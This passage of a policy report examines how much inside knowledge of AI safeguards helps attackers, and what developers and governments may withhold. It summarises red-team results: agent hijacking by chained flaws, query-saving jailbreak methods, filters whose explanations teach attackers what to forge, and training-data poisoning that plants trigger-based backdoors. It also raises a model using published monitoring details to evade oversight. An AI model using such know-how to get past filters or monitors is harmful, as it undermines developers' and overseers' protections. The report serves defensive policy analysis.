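OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) appeared on the same day and describes similar access. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI supplied prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off its system for banning accounts. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, enforcement and classifier training. Some of the weaknesses were configuration mistakes that let harmful material pass without triggering any moderation.

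CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand the product's architecture. It found two software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a way of misleading the agent, it took control in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so a stolen copy of CAISI's report would quickly have lost most of its value.

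The testers' own statements support the companies' accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped the institute's evaluations. The institute later counted dozens of vulnerabilities from its work with the two companies. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* adds that the testers received training data, which neither company lists among the things it shared.

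### Why these tests do not measure the effect

No matched team attacked the same safeguards without the inside information. Such a team might have found most of the same weaknesses a few weeks later, or hardly any of them.

The testers also had advantages besides the information. They could practise on unprotected models, attack parts of the system separately and carry on after attempts that would normally get an account banned. They talked to the developers' engineers about once a week at OpenAI and, in critical periods, daily at Anthropic. An impostor who obtained a description of a filter from a compliance desk would have none of this. OpenAI also says that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the access. It has an interest in reassuring customers, but it supports the claim by reporting that, towards the end of the work, AISI set off many moderation flags while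 developing each universal attack. An ordinary user who did that would probably have lost the account.

Test designers have good reason to inform every tester about the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, recommends that testers know at least as much about them as misusers will, because otherwise the test could make the safeguards look stronger than they are. But if every tester has the information, nobody can tell how much it helped. A developer could find out by giving the documents to a randomly chosen half of its testers and comparing how long each half takes to succeed. No developer appears to have published such a test.

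Comparing different models would be a poor substitute. UK AISI reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a briefing document.

### Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

The paper that comes closest to a direct comparison is Uber's *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026). It describes a filter for customer-facing AI agents that compares each message with lists of requests an agent should and should not handle. In the tests, six AI models attacked the filter over several turns at three levels of knowledge: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure behind the filter, and the word-for-word list of allowed requests.

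The list helped most, but even with it the most capable attacker failed more than 85% of the time. In all the other conditions, the filter stopped at least 90% of attacks. Knowing the exact model added nothing once the attacker knew a filter existed. The list therefore raised this attacker's chance of success against this filter by less than 15 percentage points, which gives a rough ceiling for m, the term in the earlier formula for how much an answer helps an impostor. But even a rise of a few points would be far above the 0.02 used in the earlier example.

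These figures probably understate what a determined person could do, because the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks. Every attacker also knew the general architecture, so the test cannot show how much that knowledge helped. Pal and colleagues consider the risk of a real attacker having the list relatively low. A compliance team might disagree, since a customer deciding whether to buy an agent could reasonably ask what it will and will not do.

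*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) reports an exploratory comparison in which secrecy made no difference. An attacker who could only guess at part of the filter's set-up still got every test request through. Hiding a detail achieves little when guessing is easy and a close guess works as well as the correct one.

*STACK* (2025) suggests that hiding which part of a system blocked a request can be worthwhile. The target was a model with separate input and output filters. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could tell the components apart, and 33% of the time when the attacker had to prepare on a substitute system. Preparing on a substitute is itself a handicap, so knowledge of the components may not explain the whole difference.

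Explaining a refusal can also help an attacker. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as a payment, while an attacker tampers with the messages and documents the agent reads. If the filter explains that a new payee must appear in two transaction records, the attacker learns what to forge.

| Filter's message after blocking an action | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed under attack |
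|---|---|---|
| Same fixed message every time | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation of the problem | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, after training against an attacker who read it | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The plain explanations helped attackers more than honest users. They may not have caused the whole increase in attack success, because the rate also rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.7%, in a separate test where the attacks were fixed in advance, so the filter's messages could not affect them. The last row shows that a filter can explain its decisions without losing much security, although the training improved those decisions as well as the wording.

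### Fewer attempts and less risk of a ban

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how many fewer queries an attacker needs when a model reveals more in each reply. They ran three kinds of attack on language models, including attempts to get harmful text and to extract hidden instructions. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the model's scores for possible next words needed about 100, and those who could read its full reasoning needed a few dozen.

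Their theory gives a minimum for the number of queries, N:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the risk of failure that the attacker will accept, and I is the number of bits each reply reveals about what the attacker is trying to find out. An attacker who accepts a failure rate of 1 in 1,024 needs 10 bits in total. That takes at least 1,000 queries at 0.01 bits per reply, or at least 100 at 0.1 bits. In the experiments, the extra information mainly helped attackers who adjusted each attempt after seeing the last reply, and was of little use to those working from a fixed list.

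A filter's live score should help an attacker in a similar way, because it would show whether a reworded request had come closer to passing. This is an inference, since Kaneko and Baldwin studied signals from the models themselves, not from separate filters.

Saving queries helps an attacker more when the developer bans accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that each query carries a 1% risk of a ban. An attacker who needs 1,000 queries then has a 0.004% chance of finishing on the same account. With 100 queries the chance is 37%, and with 30 it is 74%. In a test without bans, inside knowledge that reduced the number of queries would only have saved some time. The government tests of OpenAI's safeguards may therefore understate how much inside knowledge helps a real attacker, although the testers' other advantages have the opposite effect.

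### Knowing only that a defence exists

Vague knowledge of a defence may not help an attacker and can even hinder them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed results from 123 of the professional security testers who spent a day attacking a simulated computer network in a randomised experiment. About half faced a network that included decoys, which looked like real machines but could not be broken into. Some testers in each half read a warning that the network might contain deception.

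| Network | Successful break-ins reported, no warning | Successful break-ins reported, warning |
|---|---|---|
| Without decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| With decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

These are averages per person. On the network with decoys, warned testers set off a decoy's alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers, apparently because they went looking for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." However, only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned testers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues take this as a sign of slower progress, but it could also mean that the warning made some people more careful.

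The experiment was about network decoys, and the warning was a single sentence. A list of the fake machines would surely have helped the attackers. For AI safeguards, the nearest equivalent to the warning is telling users that a filter exists, which they can usually work out from the first blocked message.

### Which details are worth most

These results support a rough ranking, from most to least useful to an attacker.

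| Detail | Evidence | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Live filter scores | Anthropic says they sped up discovery; Kaneko and Baldwin found that similar signals cut queries about tenfold | Measured for signals from models, inferred for filters |
| Exact categories and thresholds | The list of allowed requests gave attackers the most help in the test by Pal and colleagues | Measured for one list, inferred for thresholds |
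| Architecture | Knowing the exact model added nothing for Pal and colleagues; telling filters apart probably helped in *STACK* | Partly measured, with mixed results |
| Existence of a filter | A vague warning did not help the testers studied by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues | Inferred from network decoys |

The order of the top two is uncertain because no experiment has compared them on the same filter. Thresholds may also belong lower in the ranking. Knowing that a filter blocks everything above 0.7 helps a user little without the scores, but a user who has both can see exactly how far a request is from passing.

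Knowing which categories of misuse are well defended is most useful to an attacker who doesn't mind which kind of harm the model helps with. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team (its authorised attackers) says that getting requests past one model's safeguards took about five hours in a narrow, well-defended category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A list of the well-defended categories would steer an attacker towards the others. But anyone can discover which categories are easier in an afternoon without the list, and someone who wants help with a particular pathogen cannot switch to an easier subject.

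A record of known but unfixed weaknesses can be close to a finished attack, so it doesn't fit into the ranking. It is probably worth more than anything in the table until the developer fixes the weaknesses, and very little afterwards.

The ranking also affects the channels differently. A support agent or compliance officer cannot email a live score, since the score exists only for a message that someone has just sent. An impostor would have to get into a vetted access programme to see one, or find a developer that shows scores to its users. Questionnaires and appeals are more likely to expose categories, which honest customers also need in order to know what the product will block.

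Inside knowledge is worth more to an attacker when the safeguards hold up well without secrecy. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared how well the safeguards of four leading models stood up to the same tests. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. Few attackers would set up a false company to get inside knowledge that saves them so little. Developers with the strongest safeguards therefore have the most to lose from a careless answer, although even strong safeguards can fail against experts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, and UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

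### Training data sources

Knowing where a developer gets its training data is little help in getting past a filter, but it could help someone poison the data. Documents planted on a website have no effect unless the developer collects that site and keeps the documents.

Researchers have known for some years that poisoning training data is feasible. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset.

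Souly and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, found that an attacker may need no more documents to poison a large model than a small one. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest models, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number needed stays roughly constant, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant the documents.

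Gibberish output is a nuisance, but it does not breach a safeguard. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted examples in the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A trigger phrase then made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with such requests, and again the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But they did not show that data poisoned in the first stage would still work after realistic safety training. Further training on clean data weakened one of the effects they tested, and planting more complicated behaviour might take more documents.

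How much a list of sources would help an attacker depends on how well they can guess without it. If 250 documents have to reach the model and the developer collects and keeps a share s of those planted, the attacker must plant 250/s. To use invented values, an attacker who chooses popular sites and has half the documents collected and kept must plant 500. A perfect list would reduce that to 250, a saving that would hardly justify using a false identity to get the list. An attacker who guesses among obscure sites and succeeds with one document in 100 must plant 25,000, and the same list would save them 24,750.

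Naming Wikipedia as a source therefore tells an attacker almost nothing useful. A full list of web addresses is more sensitive because it would show which small or neglected sites the developer collects, and the collection dates would show when planted text had to be in place. The rules for discarding documents may matter more than either, since even a perfect list is useless if the developer removes everything the attacker plants. The names of contractors who write examples for the later stage could be valuable too. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could infiltrate such firms, but that how feasible this is in practice has been studied less. These are inferences from how poisoning works, and none of the experiments compared an attacker who had a source list with one who did not.

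Souly and colleagues also argue that publicizing the threat helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the planted documents first and the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. This argument supports publishing source lists only if someone uses them to look for planted material. A developer that keeps its list secret still has to inspect the popular sites, because an attacker will try those first.

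## What published reports and official rulings withhold, and on what grounds

Lawmakers, companies and courts have had to decide which details of a defence the public may see, mostly without measurements of how much those details would help an attacker. They usually agree that the public can know roughly how a defence works and that some working details should stay private. They disagree more about who has to justify a refusal to disclose, and whether anyone checks the justification.

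### Rules for safety reports

The EU's code of practice separates what a developer tells the regulator from what it tells the public. Under Measure 10.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models keep detailed descriptions of their safety mitigations, which would include filters, and of the model's architecture, its evaluations and how it fits into larger systems. They give these descriptions to the AI Office on request and keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The measure does not call for an equally detailed description of the security that protects the company itself, although the AI Office can ask for evidence about it.

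Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine the mitigations. The measure does not require them to mark or explain what they remove, so a reader cannot tell whether a summary is short because the full document has little in it or because much was cut.

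California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for it allows (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removing details | Keeping safety and security measures effective; sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws |
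| Duty to mark and explain removals | None stated | Yes, as far as the reason allows |
| Who sees the fuller version | The AI Office, on request | No routine recipient |
| How long the developer keeps it | At least ten years | Five years |

The qualification in the Californian rule is useful because explaining a redaction can itself reveal sensitive details. If a developer notes that it cut two sentences on how it combines the scores of three filters, an attacker learns that there are three filters. But the qualification also lets a developer write an explanation too vague to explain anything. ZwillGen, a US law firm, warns companies against redacting so much that the disclosure no longer serves its purpose. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

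Nobody outside the company has to compare the redacted text with the original. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. Europe does the reverse: a regulator can read the details, but the public isn't told what is missing. A rule that combined the two would add little work for developers, since they already have to write the full version.

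Both systems also have rules meant to keep the government's copy confidential. The EU code applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to whatever the AI Office receives. California exempts two kinds of documents from its public records law: incident reports and assessments of the risk from internal use. Only officials with a specific need to know may see the assessments. An impostor therefore cannot get these California documents through an ordinary records request, but might get them by taking over an official's account.

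SB 53 also creates a small transparency channel by requiring developers to publish, with each new model, a way for people to contact them. The law does not require developers to answer any particular question, so they are freer to decline than European signatories are when downstream providers ask for information.

### Summaries of training data

The newer laws require developers to publish information about their training data. The AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, whether or not they have signed the code of practice. The European Commission's July 2025 template requires them to name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content, which for large companies means the top 10% of the domains they collected. It does not require them to list individual pages or works.

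A list of the largest 10% of the domains a developer collected could help someone who wants to plant corrupted documents. If the developer had collected two million domains, the list would name 200,000 of them, and the lower part could well include sites that hardly anyone maintains. The list would leave out the smallest 90%, and the detailed rules for discarding documents would stay private.

California's AB 2013 required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data by 1 January 2026. According to a legislative summary hosted by CalMatters, the duty covers generative systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again whenever a developer releases a new system or substantially changes an old one. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok learned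 from one of their drawings. The developer's summary might name a dataset and the period of collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

xAI is challenging the law in court, on the grounds that it takes the company's trade secrets and compels it to speak. A federal judge refused to stop California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continues, and on 18 November 2026 the company asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to reverse that refusal. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November. California's reply, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, is that transparency for the public is "an important governmental interest". The dispute so far is only about a temporary block, so even a win for California would not settle whether the law is valid.

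Companies have commercial and legal reasons, unrelated to data poisoning, to keep quiet about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and data was among the weakest areas. On average, companies satisfied 15% of the indicators about the size, make-up and availability of their data, and eight satisfied none. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as one cause. Anthropic settled such a case for $1.5 billion, and a published list of sources would help future claimants.

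IBM satisfied every indicator about training data, which shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business. A developer whose models attract more lawsuits and attackers may risk more by doing the same.

Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat argue in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) that companies overuse the claim that training data is intellectual property. They accept that a carefully assembled private dataset deserves protection, but note that most training data comes from public sources. This is a good answer to a company that refuses to say whether it used the web at all, but a weaker one to a company that won't disclose which data it selected, because two developers can start from the same public pages and get much better or worse models depending on what they keep.

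### Redactions that an outsider has read

The reader of a redacted report usually has to take the stated reason on trust. The research group METR has been able to check some of these reasons, because Anthropic let it read the full text of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people give it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the redactions by four criteria:

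- their general nature and scope
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of the hidden text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the labels broadly right but not exact. One of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR would have preferred to label the fifth "public safety and operational security", which suggests that the passage related partly to how Anthropic protects itself.

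In all five cases, METR thought publication would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. The withheld text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

Information left out of the report from the start seems to have mattered more than the redacted passages. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. After reading the answers, METR dropped one objection and reduced another from significant to minor. Anthropic disclosed in one answer that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of the model's training tasks. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have put each of these facts in the report. Counting the redacted passages is therefore a poor way to measure how much a company has withheld.

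In 2025, METR applied the same criteria to a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It concluded that Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the published version accurately showed where they were.

METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives readers less information about redactions than the Opus 4.6 review. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers therefore have only METR's overall judgement that the missing material would not have changed the result, whereas the Opus 4.6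 review shows how many passages are missing and why.

METR acknowledges the limits of that judgement. Any company could have left the exercise without the public knowing. METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how readily it objected to redactions. However, the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, a right that some earlier agreements had given them.

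This evidence suggests that Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting text were mostly honest in the reports that METR checked. But Anthropic volunteered for those checks, and a company with something to hide would be less likely to do so. The reports also deal mainly with what a model might do on its own. A report on filters against human misuse might contain more information that an attacker could use, which would better justify redaction.

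### Where to draw the line

Companies that withhold details of their safeguards say that attackers could use the details, competitors could copy them, and outsiders could learn about unreleased products. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds a less familiar concern, that a model developers use for their own research might, if it had harmful goals, use a public description of the monitoring to avoid it.

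Wan and colleagues answer the security argument directly for only one of their 100 indicators, which covers how a company prevents the theft of its model weights. They believe a company can give as much detail as this indicator requires "with minimal, if any, loss to security". Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for saying less on other indicators.

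An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that promised the Biden administration they would protect their model weights, 11 had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. Some then made new disclosures at the request of the academics who run the index. If security had been the real obstacle, their request would not have removed it. Nobody has tested whether the disclosures helped an attacker, but the index requires only general details, which probably would not.

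Another indicator in the same index is much harder to defend on security grounds, because it asks for the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat a developer's tests of its safeguards. These prompts include attempts to get harmful material out of the model, and some that succeeded may still work. No company satisfied this indicator. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing a system's design and evaluation methods, but sharing test prompts, filter thresholds and ways round the filters only through trusted channels.

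| Detail | Wan and colleagues | Sidhpurwala and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of safeguard in use | Publish | Publish | Publish in outline |
| Evaluation of safeguards | Publish results, code and prompts | Publish methods, restrict attack prompts | Publish in outline, restrict sensitive findings |
| Filter thresholds and set-up | Not among the indicators | Restrict thresholds | Restrict |

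The three papers agree on the first row and nearly agree on the third. They disagree mainly over test prompts, which researchers need more than any other detail and attackers could obviously use. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot check a claim that a filter stops 99% of attacks, because the figure depends on which attacks the developer tried.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues base their position on open-source software, whose early critics feared that published code would help attackers. In practice, they argue, publication led people to find and fix flaws sooner. The comparison suits a safeguard's design better than its settings, since an outsider can suggest a better design but has little to contribute to a threshold. This line is hard to keep even in their own proposal, which would have software generate each system's public documentation automatically from sources that include the filters'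 configuration files, with their thresholds. Unless someone filtered the output, the documentation would include the details they recommend withholding.

In one invented example, users trick a medical chatbot into giving dangerous advice by mentioning celebrities' health fads. The company fixes the filter, then publishes a note describing the trick and the repair. Because the company's filter is already fixed, the note mainly helps other developers with the same weakness, but it would also help attackers who wanted to try the trick elsewhere.

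Charnock and colleagues draw a different line, between the training that shapes how a model behaves and the safeguards that catch particular violations. They argue that describing the training will generally not expose a specific weakness, but describing a monitoring set-up might. Yet two of the four disclosures they would prioritise concern which safeguards are in place and which kinds of worrying behaviour the developer monitors. They regard the risk as minimal if the answers stay general. But a list of monitored behaviours also shows, by omission, which ones the developer may have overlooked, so even general answers need some care.

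#### Security as an excuse

A company may cite security when it is worried about embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be reluctant to publish stress test results that point to weak safeguards. They add that pressure to publish could discourage developers from looking for weaknesses. Wan and colleagues report the reasons three companies gave for declining to take part in the transparency index, and none concerned security. One company did not regard itself as an AI developer, one thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to other businesses, and one said it was too busy.

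A developer may redact a test result to protect security or to avoid embarrassment, and the two motives are hard to separate because the same fact can serve both. If a test defeated a filter in 20 minutes, that result is embarrassing, and it is useful to attackers while the weakness remains. Repairing the filter removes most of the security reason for withholding the result but not the embarrassment. A redaction that stays in place long after the repair therefore deserves more suspicion than a fresh one. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the original text for five years, so it could be compared with the redacted version during that time, but the law does not require anyone to make the comparison.

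#### Published system prompts

Developers differ on whether to disclose system prompts, the standing instructions given to a chatbot. Anthropic publishes those for its chat products, while Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot's rules confidential until students extracted them. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM each satisfied all four of the transparency index's indicators on model behaviour, one of which requires disclosing the default system prompt of at least one product.

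Claude Fable 5's safeguards withstood FAR.AI's tests even though Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts, which suggests that publication does no serious damage. This evidence is not conclusive, because separate filters provide much of the protection and Anthropic does not publish their thresholds. Nobody has compared the same model with its prompt hidden and with it published. Hiding a prompt may delay its disclosure only briefly, since users can try to make the model repeat it. A developer that keeps thresholds and secrets out of the prompt loses little by publishing it.

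### When governments have to justify a secret

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request details of the systems governments use to detect fraud and defend computers. These laws do not apply to private AI developers, but the people who rule on the requests must judge, much as developers do, whether knowing how a defence works would help someone defeat it.

British law lets a public body withhold information if disclosing it would be likely to harm the prevention or detection of crime and the public interest favours secrecy. In 2006, the tribunal in *Hogan and Oxford City Council v Information Commissioner* ruled that the public body must show that disclosure would cause a harm that is "real, actual or of substance", not just a remote possibility. The case concerned the identification numbers of council vehicles, which the council feared criminals would use to disguise stolen cars.

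The Department for Work and Pensions has used this kind of argument about software that looks for fraud in claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main welfare benefit. In 2024, after a freedom-of-information request, it released an internal analysis of the software's fairness to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The analysis showed that the software selected some groups for investigation more than others, but the department blacked out which groups, arguing that fraudsters could use the details to get round the system. The redaction withheld the fact that mattered most to the people affected. It may also have had some security value, since a fraudster who knew which claimants the software rarely selected could pose as one of them.

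#### Who has to prove harm in the United States

A US federal agency that refuses a request for records has to justify its refusal in court, but for some secrets the standard is easy to meet. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a law firm wanted the tax authority's guidelines for settling disputes over a kind of tax shelter. The appeals court held that the agency only had to show a reasonable expectation of some risk that people would use the guidelines to break the law, not prove that anyone would. Almost any description of an AI system's filter would meet that standard.

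The agency has even less to prove to a court when it withholds the rules that select tax returns for audit, the real-world counterpart of the secret audit threshold discussed earlier. After researchers won a ruling in 1979 that threatened to expose data behind those rules, Congress changed the law in 1981. The government may now keep the selection standards secret if the Treasury determines that publishing them would seriously impair tax enforcement.

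Courts have often decided cases about security arrangements on the wording of a law. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State asked for maps that showed how far an explosion at a nearby naval base might reach. The Navy argued that the maps would help an attacker. The Supreme Court ruled against the Navy because the exemption it relied on covered only matters such as staff rules. The justices acknowledged the security concern and suggested that other exemptions might apply.

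An Illinois court reached the opposite result after examining the evidence of harm more closely. In 2018, Matt Chapman asked Chicago for the names of the tables and columns in its parking-ticket database, much like the column names that can reveal a company's software in a reply to an access request. The city's head of information security testified that the names would help an attacker, while an expert for Chapman said they would add little. Illinois law required the city to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. The trial judge found that it had not, and an appeals court agreed.

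In *Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the decision. It held that the law exempts "file layouts" in all cases, so the city did not have to prove harm. The court made no finding that the names were dangerous, and the judge who had considered how much they would be likely to help an attacker favoured disclosure. One case cannot show that such claims are usually exaggerated, but this one shows that a security officer's claim may not survive questioning by another expert.

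#### The mosaic argument in court

American agencies have also cited the mosaic effect as a reason to withhold facts that are harmless on their own, an argument that lawyers call the mosaic theory. Its best-known success came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government refused to name hundreds of people it had detained, arguing that a full list would let terrorists work out how the investigation was going. A trial judge ordered the release of most of the names, but in 2003 a divided appeals court reversed the order in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice*, and the names stayed secret. The majority deferred to the government's judgement about national security.

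David Pozen, now a law professor at Columbia University, criticised this use of the theory in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He accepted that adversaries combine harmless facts, but objected that agencies had begun to apply the idea so broadly that nobody could prove them wrong. He argued that judges should examine such claims more strictly.

If 20 related facts are already public, a new one can combine with them in more than a million ways (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal, because a person who requests the new fact cannot show that every combination is harmless, while the agency needs to describe only one that is dangerous. If the agency does not want to describe it in public, it can explain it to a judge in private.

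British guidance allows public bodies to consider what someone could piece together from several disclosures, but the resulting harm must still meet the usual test for withholding information. An AI developer could hold itself to the same standard. The breach of Claude Mythos Preview showed that the danger is real. But a developer that refuses a question for this reason should be able to tell at least a trusted reviewer what the other pieces are and what an attacker could do with all of them together. Otherwise, the developer could use the same argument to refuse any question, including those it already answers on its website.

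#### Secrecy without a check in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many agencies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators to anyone, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil rights groups sued, and a Dutch court ruled on the secrecy.

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court did not order the state to publish the model, because the case was about human rights, not access to information. It accepted neither side's description of how the system worked, because it had too little information to check either. The state's secrecy counted against it because, without insight into the model or other safeguards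 to compensate, the court could not conclude that the intrusion was justified. The government did not appeal.

The ruling left room for a state to keep the details from the public if someone independent can examine them. It binds governments, which can investigate people who never agreed to deal with them, whereas an AI company's customers can usually go elsewhere. But like the Dutch state, a company that asks a regulator or a bank to trust a filter it will not let anyone inspect has no evidence to offer.

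After information requests and long negotiations, the city of Rotterdam gave the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports the code and trained model for a system that scored welfare recipients for fraud risk. In 2023, Lighthouse and Wired showed that a person's score depended partly on characteristics such as age, gender, parenthood and command of Dutch, which they could not have established from a general description. Rotterdam had stopped using the system in 2021, so a fraudster could gain little by studying it unless a later system reused its rules.

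## Ways to answer an inquiry without giving away exploitable detail

Developers can limit what an inquiry reveals by controlling who gets an answer, how much it contains and whether the asker can keep a record of the details. Refusing every question about safeguards would also stop impostors, but it would leave honest customers and researchers with nothing to check. Hardly anyone has measured how well these methods work at an AI developer. Most of the evidence comes from the false requests, contest calls and leaks described earlier, and from lawsuits over training data.

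### Checking who is asking

Staff can catch many impostors by replying through contact details that the asker did not supply. If an email claims to come from a bank's security officer, the employee can ignore the phone number in the signature, find the bank's switchboard in an existing contract or an official register, and ask for the officer by name to confirm that they sent the questions. Such a call takes minutes and would probably have stopped the leaks at the 19 organisations that sent personal data to a similar-looking email address in the experiment by Bufalieri and colleagues. It might also have exposed the forged police request to Discord, because an officer on the phone could have denied sending it.

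Calling an inquirer's company back will not expose a fake company that has its own website, phone number and receptionist. To catch one, the developer has to ask for something an attacker cannot set up in a week, such as several years of company accounts. Honest start-ups don't have these either, so they would wait longer or learn less. Calling back also won't reveal that a real employee intends to pass the answer on.

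Developers that receive many inquiries can verify inquirers through a portal. They verify an organisation once, give named people accounts with a second login step, and answer sensitive questions only through those accounts. This saves regular customers from proving who they are each time. However, anyone who steals or buys an account is treated as verified, as happened with the portal that was meant to screen out fake police requests. Accounts should therefore expire after a few months, and developers should still follow up unusual questions with a phone call.

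For urgent requests, a second employee who has not dealt with the asker can decide whether to reply. If each of two people misses one false request in five and they judge independently, only one in 25 gets past both. The second person may approve a request because the first did, which brings the rate back towards one in five, so it helps to show them the original request without their colleague's opinion. A delay could be fatal when the police are looking for a kidnapped child, but nobody's safety depends on learning a filter's threshold immediately, so staff can treat urgency in that kind of question as a reason to slow down.

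Courts have gone further. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to train models, and the publishers' lawyers and experts may inspect training data. *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, sets the conditions for inspecting data held by Microsoft. The publishers must name each visitor at least five business days before a first visit. Visitors sign a confidentiality agreement, show government photo identification and log their arrival and departure times. An impostor would find it very hard to get through these checks, mainly because the court already knows who the parties are, whereas a developer who receives a questionnaire from a stranger does not already know who the sender is.

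### Controlling what the answer contains

A developer can send every question about safeguards to one desk, whether it arrives through support, sales, the press office or the research programme, so that an impostor can't approach a dozen employees in the hope that one is careless. The desk's staff record who asked, how they verified that person's identity and what they disclosed.

Before replying, the desk should check what it has told everyone, because one attacker can write under several names. The simplest rule is to treat anything it has sent to an unchecked asker as public. The desk can then judge a new answer together with all the earlier ones, which the three departments in the earlier mosaic example could not do. However, a single desk makes honest askers queue, and an attacker who deceives it has no other department to get past. The log would also be worth stealing, so it should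 hold reference numbers for standard answers instead of the confidential text.

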